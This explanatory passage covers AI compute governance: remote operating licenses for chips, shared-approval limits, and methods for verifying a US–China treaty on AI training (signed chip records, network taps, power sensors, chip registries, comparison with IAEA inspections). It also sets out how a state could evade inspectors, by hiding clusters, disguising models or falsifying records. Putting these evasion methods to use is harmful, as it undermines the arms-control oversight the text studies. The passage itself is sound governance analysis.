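China raised the objection in July 2025, when the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulators cited American experts' claims that the chips could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales weeks earlier.

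Nvidia denied the allegations, and the dispute did not establish that the H20 had a kill switch. But it showed that American proposals for such functions can make foreign governments suspicious of chips that don't have them. This suspicion is hard to remove because a buyer can't easily prove that a complex chip contains no hidden function.

Chinese purchases did not recover. None of the sales the Commerce Department approved had shipped by May 2026, and Nvidia's data center revenue in China was near zero late that year. The security dispute may have contributed to the collapse, but American export rules were also changing, and the Chinese government had been using earlier controls to justify investment in its own chipmakers. The collapse is therefore weak evidence of how many customers an operating license would drive away in countries that have better relations with the United States.

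### Limits on the supplier's power to disable chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high. A buyer state might accept it more readily if the supplier's government could not act alone, had to act slowly, or had to prove its case first. But these limits would also help a government that really had seized a data center.

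**Shared approval.** In the earlier example, where six of nine approvers must sign, it takes four refusals to stop the chips, so the United States could not stop them alone. The buyer state could hold one of the nine keys. If it then seized a data center, it would need five other approvers to sign its renewals, which seems unlikely after an invasion but possible after a nationalization that looks legal. The approvers would also have to control firmware updates that affect the license check. Otherwise, Nvidia could bypass the approvers under pressure from Washington. Ansari notes that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail and that it is unclear what should happen when an approver doesn't respond.

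One-year licenses would give the buyer state time to negotiate or find other chips, but a government that seized the data center could use up to 876 million chip-hours. It might work better to give one-year licenses to 5,000 of the 100,000 chips, reserved for hospitals and other essential services, and 30-day licenses to the rest. A seizure would then yield at most about 112 million chip-hours, which is 56% more than if every license lasted 30 days but far less than if every license lasted a year. The essential services could keep running through a dispute of several months.

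**Disabling only after a proven breach.** The issuer could promise to keep renewing licenses until an independent panel found that the host state had broken the agreement. If the panel took 90 days and the last licenses then ran for another 30, whoever seized the data center could use the chips for 120 days, or 288 million chip-hours, four times as much as without the hearing. After an open invasion, the panel might need only a day, because nobody would dispute the facts. A secret order to a cooperative operator would be much harder to prove, since most of the evidence would be inside a building the accused government controls.

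## Verifying an agreement between rival states

Even when a government has willingly signed a treaty, it controls the buildings that hold most of the evidence about its AI work. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit large training runs, and Chinese inspectors come to Johor to find out what the 1,000 H100s have been used for. The operator lets them in and its paperwork is in order, but the inspectors still have little reason to believe the paperwork.

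Export controls are one-sided. The US government decides what evidence satisfies it, and it can rely on Nvidia, which has to obey American law. A record signed with Nvidia's keys is therefore good evidence for US officials, but it is poor evidence for a Chinese inspector because the US government could order Nvidia to sign something false. American inspectors would have the same doubts about records from Huawei's chips.

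A state can also deceive inspectors more thoroughly than a smuggler can, because it can tell the chip designer, the factory, the data center and the power company to give the same false account. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that security engineers rarely plan for this case. Someone who distrusts a cloud company, for example, normally relies on the company that made its chips. The study, a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, draws on interviews with 18 experts.

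The inspected state will not let its rival copy its models or code, so the evidence has to convince inspectors that the state is complying without revealing much else. Each state would also be both inspector and inspected. If China wants to attach a device to the servers in Johor, it will have to accept the same device in its own data centers, which gives both governments a reason to choose equipment that can't be used to spy.

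### Declared work and undeclared work

Under Baker and colleagues' plan, each state declares its large AI data centers and their uses. Inspectors then try to confirm that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses.

A declared use can break the agreement if the declaration is false, for example if the state says it trained a small model when it trained a large one. It can also break the agreement if the declaration is true but describes something forbidden, such as releasing a model that has not passed its safety tests. Undeclared work can take place on spare chips in a known data center or at a site the inspectors do not know about.

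A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data center, the state will build the data center, and the agreement will be only about 20% effective. Spending more on inspecting declared sites would hardly change that.

Some agreements need fewer checks. If the two states agreed only to limit how many AI chips each may own, inspectors would just have to look for hidden chips. They would not need to know what any chip was doing. But such a limit would restrict medical research as much as the training of dangerous models.

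The plan covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. The 1,000 chips in Johor are too few to fall under the plan on their own. They would fall under it if the company or government that controlled them also controlled several similar sites, because the plan adds up all the chips that one company or government controls, wherever they are.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that could in principle serve both goals on its own, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six.

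| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the chip's work | A rival may have designed the chip |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | No complete method for analyzing the samples |
| Analog sensors | Power readings, combined with re-running parts of the work | Imprecise estimates |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff who report a violation | A small, loyal group may keep silent |
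| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff tell inspectors | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying | Other states can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that depend on people could start soonest, because governments already run whistleblower programs and spy agencies and conduct interviews. Large AI projects also involve many people who might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models.

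The plan would have relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors guard, so that whistleblowers could talk safely even in a police state. Every visit would last the same time, so the employer could not tell who had said something. This might still fail if a state gave the forbidden work to a few dozen people it had vetted and watched closely. It will also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the engineering, since fewer people will know what a project is doing.

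### Records signed by the chip

Evidence from inside the chip would depend on secure boot, a startup check that the chip runs only approved software. Under an agreement, that software would also log the chip's work. The chip would then sign a certificate recording, for example, which code and training data produced a model. Inspectors would compare the certificates with the state's declarations.

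A state could try to hide a forbidden training run by deleting its certificate. To prevent this, the chip could count its certificates in memory that the owner can't change. If the count is 412 and the state hands over 409, the inspectors know that three are missing.

A related feature, Confidential Computing, would protect both sides' secrets. Each side loads encrypted material into the chip, which runs only a program that both sides have read beforehand. The inspectors could test a model without seeing its weights, and the state that owns the model would not see the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this kind of technology in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Ansari thinks that, until it works reliably across whole clusters, it is better suited to small tests on a single chip than to certifying a large training run.

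These records are worthless to inspectors who can't trust the chip. Nvidia could have built in a hidden function that signs false certificates, and a Chinese inspector would have no way of noticing it from the outside. One way to check is to take some chips apart:

1. The maker discloses its design.
2. The inspectors pick chips at random, strip off their layers one at a time and photograph each under an electron microscope.
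3. They compare the pictures with the disclosed design.
4. They search the design itself for hidden functions, because a perfect match shows only that the factory built what the maker disclosed.

A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with details a few nanometers wide. Inspectors could speed up the inspection by taking a different layer from each of many identical chips, though this destroys all of them. They could also examine only the part that handles security, if they can confirm that it isn't a decoy and that the rest of the chip depends on it. In either case, Nvidia would have to show a rival government designs it now guards closely. It would also have to give up its sole power to approve firmware, because otherwise it could replace trustworthy firmware the day after the inspection.

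Outside attackers are another reason for doubt. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 flaws found during 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. The H100 has both secure boot and Confidential Computing, but Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers to get past the current versions. Replacing 4 million insecure chips, roughly the number of data center GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

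Even on a perfectly secure chip, the software that writes the log would still have to recognize which numbers in the chip's memory are a model and which are training data. An operator could disguise a forbidden model as the results of a weather simulation, and nobody has yet shown how to catch every such disguise.

### Copies of the traffic between chips

A network tap avoids some of this distrust because it is a separate device that the states could design together and make much simpler than an AI chip. It copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, including the small programs that tell each chip what to calculate. Inspectors compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Chips training a larger model generally exchange larger updates. For example, if the operator in Johor had declared a model with 14 billion parameters, it would need to explain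 updates large enough for 100 billion.

Both states have to trust the tap. The inspected state may fear that the tap sends secrets abroad or can shut down the servers on command, and the inspectors may fear that the inspected state has altered it. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same published design, watch the taps being made, take random samples apart and put the rest in tamper-evident cases. The taps would have no connection to the Internet.

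Engineers could add taps to existing equipment between servers, but these would miss any data that stays inside a server. Capturing everything would require copying the data that passes between the eight chips in each server, or between each chip and its memory. Those connections are about ten times faster than the ones between servers and often proprietary, and the memory comes in the same package as the chip, so engineers would have to redesign the hardware around the chip.

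Even the slower taps would copy too much data to keep. At 100 gigabytes a second for each of the 125 servers in Johor, they would copy about 1.1 billion gigabytes a day. Keeping one millionth of that would leave about 1,100 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary disk.

Interpreting the sample is harder. Inspectors could predict the traffic from the declared program or try to reconstruct the program from the traffic, but Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. Encryption would also make the samples unreadable unless the inspected state shared its keys, and inspectors would have to make sure no hidden cable carried data around the taps.

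The inspected state would not let the samples leave the country, so the analysis needs a place where neither side can cheat. The proposed solution is a small "trusted cluster" of computers that the inspectors would supply and operate in a room guarded by the inspected state. A lot of data could go in, but only a short result, such as pass or fail, could come out. The guards would search the inspectors for storage devices when they left and might line the room with metal to block radio signals.

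### Power readings and repeated work

Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as a chip's power draw, temperature or magnetic field. They are simpler than taps and work with existing chips of any make. One sensor per chip would give the best readings but could require making and installing millions of them. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

The readings can show roughly how long the chips were working, but not what they were working on. The plan therefore also checks the declared work, using the copies of a model that developers regularly save during training. The inspectors randomly pick some of the intervals between copies, load the copy from the start of each interval into the trusted cluster, and run the same code on the same data. If the declaration is true, the result should nearly match the next saved copy.

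The odds are the same as when inspectors sample chips for tampering. If the state invented 100 of 1,000 intervals, re-running 30 would almost certainly expose it, using about 3% of the original run's computing power. But a state could also join two genuine training runs and present them as one. Only the interval where they meet would be false, and the inspectors would have a 3% chance of picking it. They would need to check every interval with tests that take less computing power, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's weights.

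A state might also submit code that appears to train a model but actually copies in one it trained earlier. Researchers have proposed requiring a random starting point and a random order for the training data, so that nobody can prepare the numbers in advance. These defenses have had limited testing, and new tricks may defeat them.

Once the inspectors have confirmed the declared work, they can ask whether it explains all the time the chips were running:

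chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful work on the model. Suppose the operator in Johor ran its 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and declared a training run of 10²⁴ operations. At peak speed, an H100 can do about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the inspectors assume a utilization of 50%, which good engineers commonly reach in training, the declared run would have needed only about 561,000 chip-hours. The other 159,000 could have gone into a secret run of about 2.8 × 10²³ operations.

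There may have been no secret run, because at a utilization of 39%, the declared run would have taken all 720,000 chip-hours. Inspectors can't determine from the meter alone whether there was a secret run or the declared run was inefficient, because utilization can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work.

With more detailed readings, inspectors could compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared program produces in the trusted cluster. Estimates based on the energy used are less exact, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory and because weather affects their output. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the chips' output varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day. Small violations would fall within the margin of error, so these methods are most useful when a violation requires a lot of computing power.

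The inspectors may not be able to trust the rival's chips in the trusted cluster either. If the Chinese inspectors re-ran the Johor program on H100s, a hidden function in those chips might produce whatever result the American government wanted. They could ask the operator to convert the program to run on Chinese chips, but that takes work, and the results would not match exactly because different chips round differently. Imitating an H100 in software on other hardware would be about 10,000 times more expensive than using the real chip, according to one expert interviewed, so it is practical only for very small tests.

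### Slower connections between groups of chips

Inspectors could also check compliance without analyzing what the chips compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors limiting the connections between groups of chips. For instance, 128 chips could keep their fast connections to each other but have only a slow connection to anything outside the group. The group could still run a finished chatbot, because text requires little data, but it could not exchange updates fast enough to join a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building and its cables, but they would not have to see any code.

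Suppose the limit is one megabyte a second. At about four bytes per token, that allows 250,000 tokens a second. A full update for a model with 14 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 28 gigabytes and would take nearly eight hours to send.

But training methods that need little communication keep improving. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. With that reduction, the same update would take less than five minutes. He also mentions INTELLECT-1, a training run in which distant groups of chips exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. An agreement that set the limit today would probably have to tighten it within a few years, and at some point the limit would slow ordinary chatbots too.

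### Chips that refuse forbidden work

The methods described so far work at sites the inspectors know about. A "compliance-locked" chip would be unable to run any work that broke the agreement, wherever the chip was. A state could hide a data center full of these chips, but it could not use them for a forbidden training run without breaking the lock. The lock could be built into the chip or into a sealed case around the whole server. In practice, the chip would need an operating license, which the inspectors would renew only after checking the chip's records.

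Baker and colleagues warn about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement. A rival that controlled the lock would have the same power over the other that buyer states object to in operating licenses. The plan would therefore require several parties to approve any shutdown, but this does not remove the political objection. According to Ansari, Petrie and colleagues doubt that fully automatic checks on the chip are feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

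A compromise would let the inspectors see the licenses but not refuse them. The inspected state would use a small group of its own chips to approve licenses for all the others, and the inspectors would monitor every message to and from that group, so they would know which chips were running. If license requests came from many chips at a site the state had never declared, the inspectors could demand an explanation. The state would need to keep backups of the approving chips in secure places, because sabotaging that group would stop all the other chips.

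This arrangement seems better for two rivals if each mainly wants to know whether the other is cheating. Neither government could use it to shut down the other's economy, so both would have less reason to look for a way around it. It would not help against a state that had decided to break the agreement openly.

### Looking for chips that nobody declared

If chips have no built-in lock, inspectors have to find any hidden chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, only a few of which are likely to contain AI chips, but fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

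The first step would be a registry in which owners enter every chip and its location, and which they update with each sale. The inspectors could then compare it with the factories' production records:

chips that should be there = chips at the start + made + imported − exported − destroyed

Visits to a sample of registered chips can't reveal chips that were never registered, so the production records matter most. A state could falsify them by listing good chips as defective, so inspectors would have to watch the factory and count the rejects before they were destroyed. Many of the most advanced factories are in Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognize, so even finding someone to sign for the records would be a diplomatic problem.

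Even a small error in the registry can leave enough chips unrecorded for a hidden cluster. If a country has 4 million chips and the registry misses 1% of them, 40,000 chips are unrecorded, which is eight times the number a state would need for a hidden cluster of 5,000.

Existing chips are harder to trace because nobody registered them when they were new. China would have to declare any smuggled Nvidia chips, possibly hundreds of thousands, to the United States, whose laws the smugglers broke. It would be unlikely to do so unless the agreement barred the United States from demanding the chips back or using the list to prosecute the middlemen.

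Satellites and power records are mainly useful for finding large data centers. Infrared images can show a data center's heat, and analysts can look for unexplained demand on the power grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a search for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. If those were H100s, they would draw over 60 megawatts.

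A state could hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s in a factory or underground, because it would draw only about 6 megawatts. In six months, at 40% of peak speed, those chips could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the European Union's threshold. The state could also split them among several smaller sites. Satellite searches would probably miss such a project, so inspectors would depend on the registry and on people who know about the project. Baker and colleagues give the example of underwater data centers, which satellites can't see. Only a few companies know how to build them, and an employee might reveal the project.

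### Chips made without the function

Controls built into chips only cover the chips that have them. A Huawei chip doesn't carry Nvidia's keys, so it can't answer a landmark with a signature that matches Nvidia's public records. It would also keep running if an American regulator stopped issuing licenses. Even if every Nvidia chip had a perfect lock, China could do the training the agreement forbids on its own chips, which may already equal about a million H100s.

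An agreement could require Chinese makers to add the same functions, which is technically plausible because Huawei has worked on its own version of Confidential Computing. But American inspectors would then be relying on Chinese-designed chips and would want to take them apart, just as the Chinese would want to take apart Nvidia's. Inspectors would also have to watch every factory that could make AI chips, because one factory that left out the functions could supply a secret project.

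Devices outside the chip are better suited to verifying an agreement between rival states. Taps would need different connectors for Chinese servers, and inspectors would have to learn how the Chinese chips work, but neither side would have to trust the other's keys. Rivals therefore have good reason to begin with sensors, taps and inspections, even though functions inside the chip might eventually give more precise evidence.

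### What would be ready in time

Ansari finds that the three methods a treaty needs most are also the least mature: counting operations on the chip, proving how a developer trained a model, and enforcing limits in the hardware. Most of the tools governments could use today, such as cloud companies' billing records and export controls, work best when a government regulates companies on its own territory. On-site inspections are the main exception.

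*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates how long some methods would take to prepare. The table lists its November 2024 estimates beside Ansari's April 2026 ratings.

| Method | Ansari's rating | Estimated time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections on site | Usable now | None, if states grant access |
| Registry of chips and owners | Near-term | Less than a year |
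| Location check | Near-term in software, research needed for tamper-resistant hardware | At least two years if it has to withstand a state |
| FlexHEG processor added to existing chips | Research needed | One to two years, plus about a year of production |

These periods start when someone pays for the work, and little money has gone into it. Baker and colleagues put 2024 grants for FlexHEG research at $4.1 million, which would buy about 14 eight-chip H100 servers.

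The two papers draw different conclusions from similar facts. The 2024 paper is optimistic because access can often replace technology. Inspectors who may walk through the building, count the chips and leave cameras behind don't need a perfect chip. Ansari worries more about how long the hardware will take. Governments can require new functions in nearly all AI chips only while a few companies make them, and China is working hard to stop depending on those companies. He cites a model in which very strict export controls make a rival develop its own chips sooner. Controls that keep chips out of China may therefore shorten the time in which a treaty could still cover most of the supply.

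An agreement signed in 2027 would require on-site inspections. The technology for these inspections exists, but both governments would find it hard to grant the necessary access. If they wait for less intrusive hardware, Chinese factories may by then no longer need anything the agreement could withhold.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker and colleagues based their two goals on a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses. The agency compares a state's declarations of its nuclear material with what its inspectors find. It uses the seals and cameras mentioned earlier, and it checks the design of a new facility during construction so that nobody can add a hidden room or pipe. To look for undeclared activity, it uses satellite images and environmental samples. It has also often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

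Much of this would work for AI chips. Inspectors could look for hidden rooms in new data centers, for example, and the registry of chips would correspond to the nuclear material accounts. Inspectors could also protect secrets as nuclear inspectors do, by reading their instruments on site with the owner's staff present and letting the owner examine a sample of the instruments for hidden functions.

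The comparison with nuclear inspections fails for a chip's past use. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can wipe from a wall long after the work has stopped. A computation leaves no such trace, so once someone has deleted the logs and moved the model, neither a microscope nor a chemical test can show whether a chip trained a forbidden model or forecast the weather.

A finished AI model is also easier to hide than plutonium. A state that secretly makes plutonium has to store it somewhere and can use each kilogram only once. A model is easy to copy and carry away, so destroying the chips would not undo a violation.

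Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed for a model of a given ability, whereas the plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Inspectors who could reliably detect a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips might find a few years later that 500 were enough for a model of the same ability. Baker and colleagues therefore do not expect verification to keep any particular ability out of reach forever. They see it as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defenses before others catch up.

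Computation leaves no trace, so inspectors need a continuous record of what AI chips do. If the meters in Johor failed for three days, the 1,000 chips could do about 10²³ operations in that time, and inspectors who visited later could not find out what they were. The operator might blame a power surge, perhaps truthfully, so the agreement would have to specify in advance how much missing time is allowed and what happens beyond that limit. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely, and then temporarily shutting down the site. If a state refuses to cooperate, the others could treat the refusal as a violation. The IAEA reports serious cases to the United Nations Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto a decision there, so they would have to settle a dispute over Johor between themselves.
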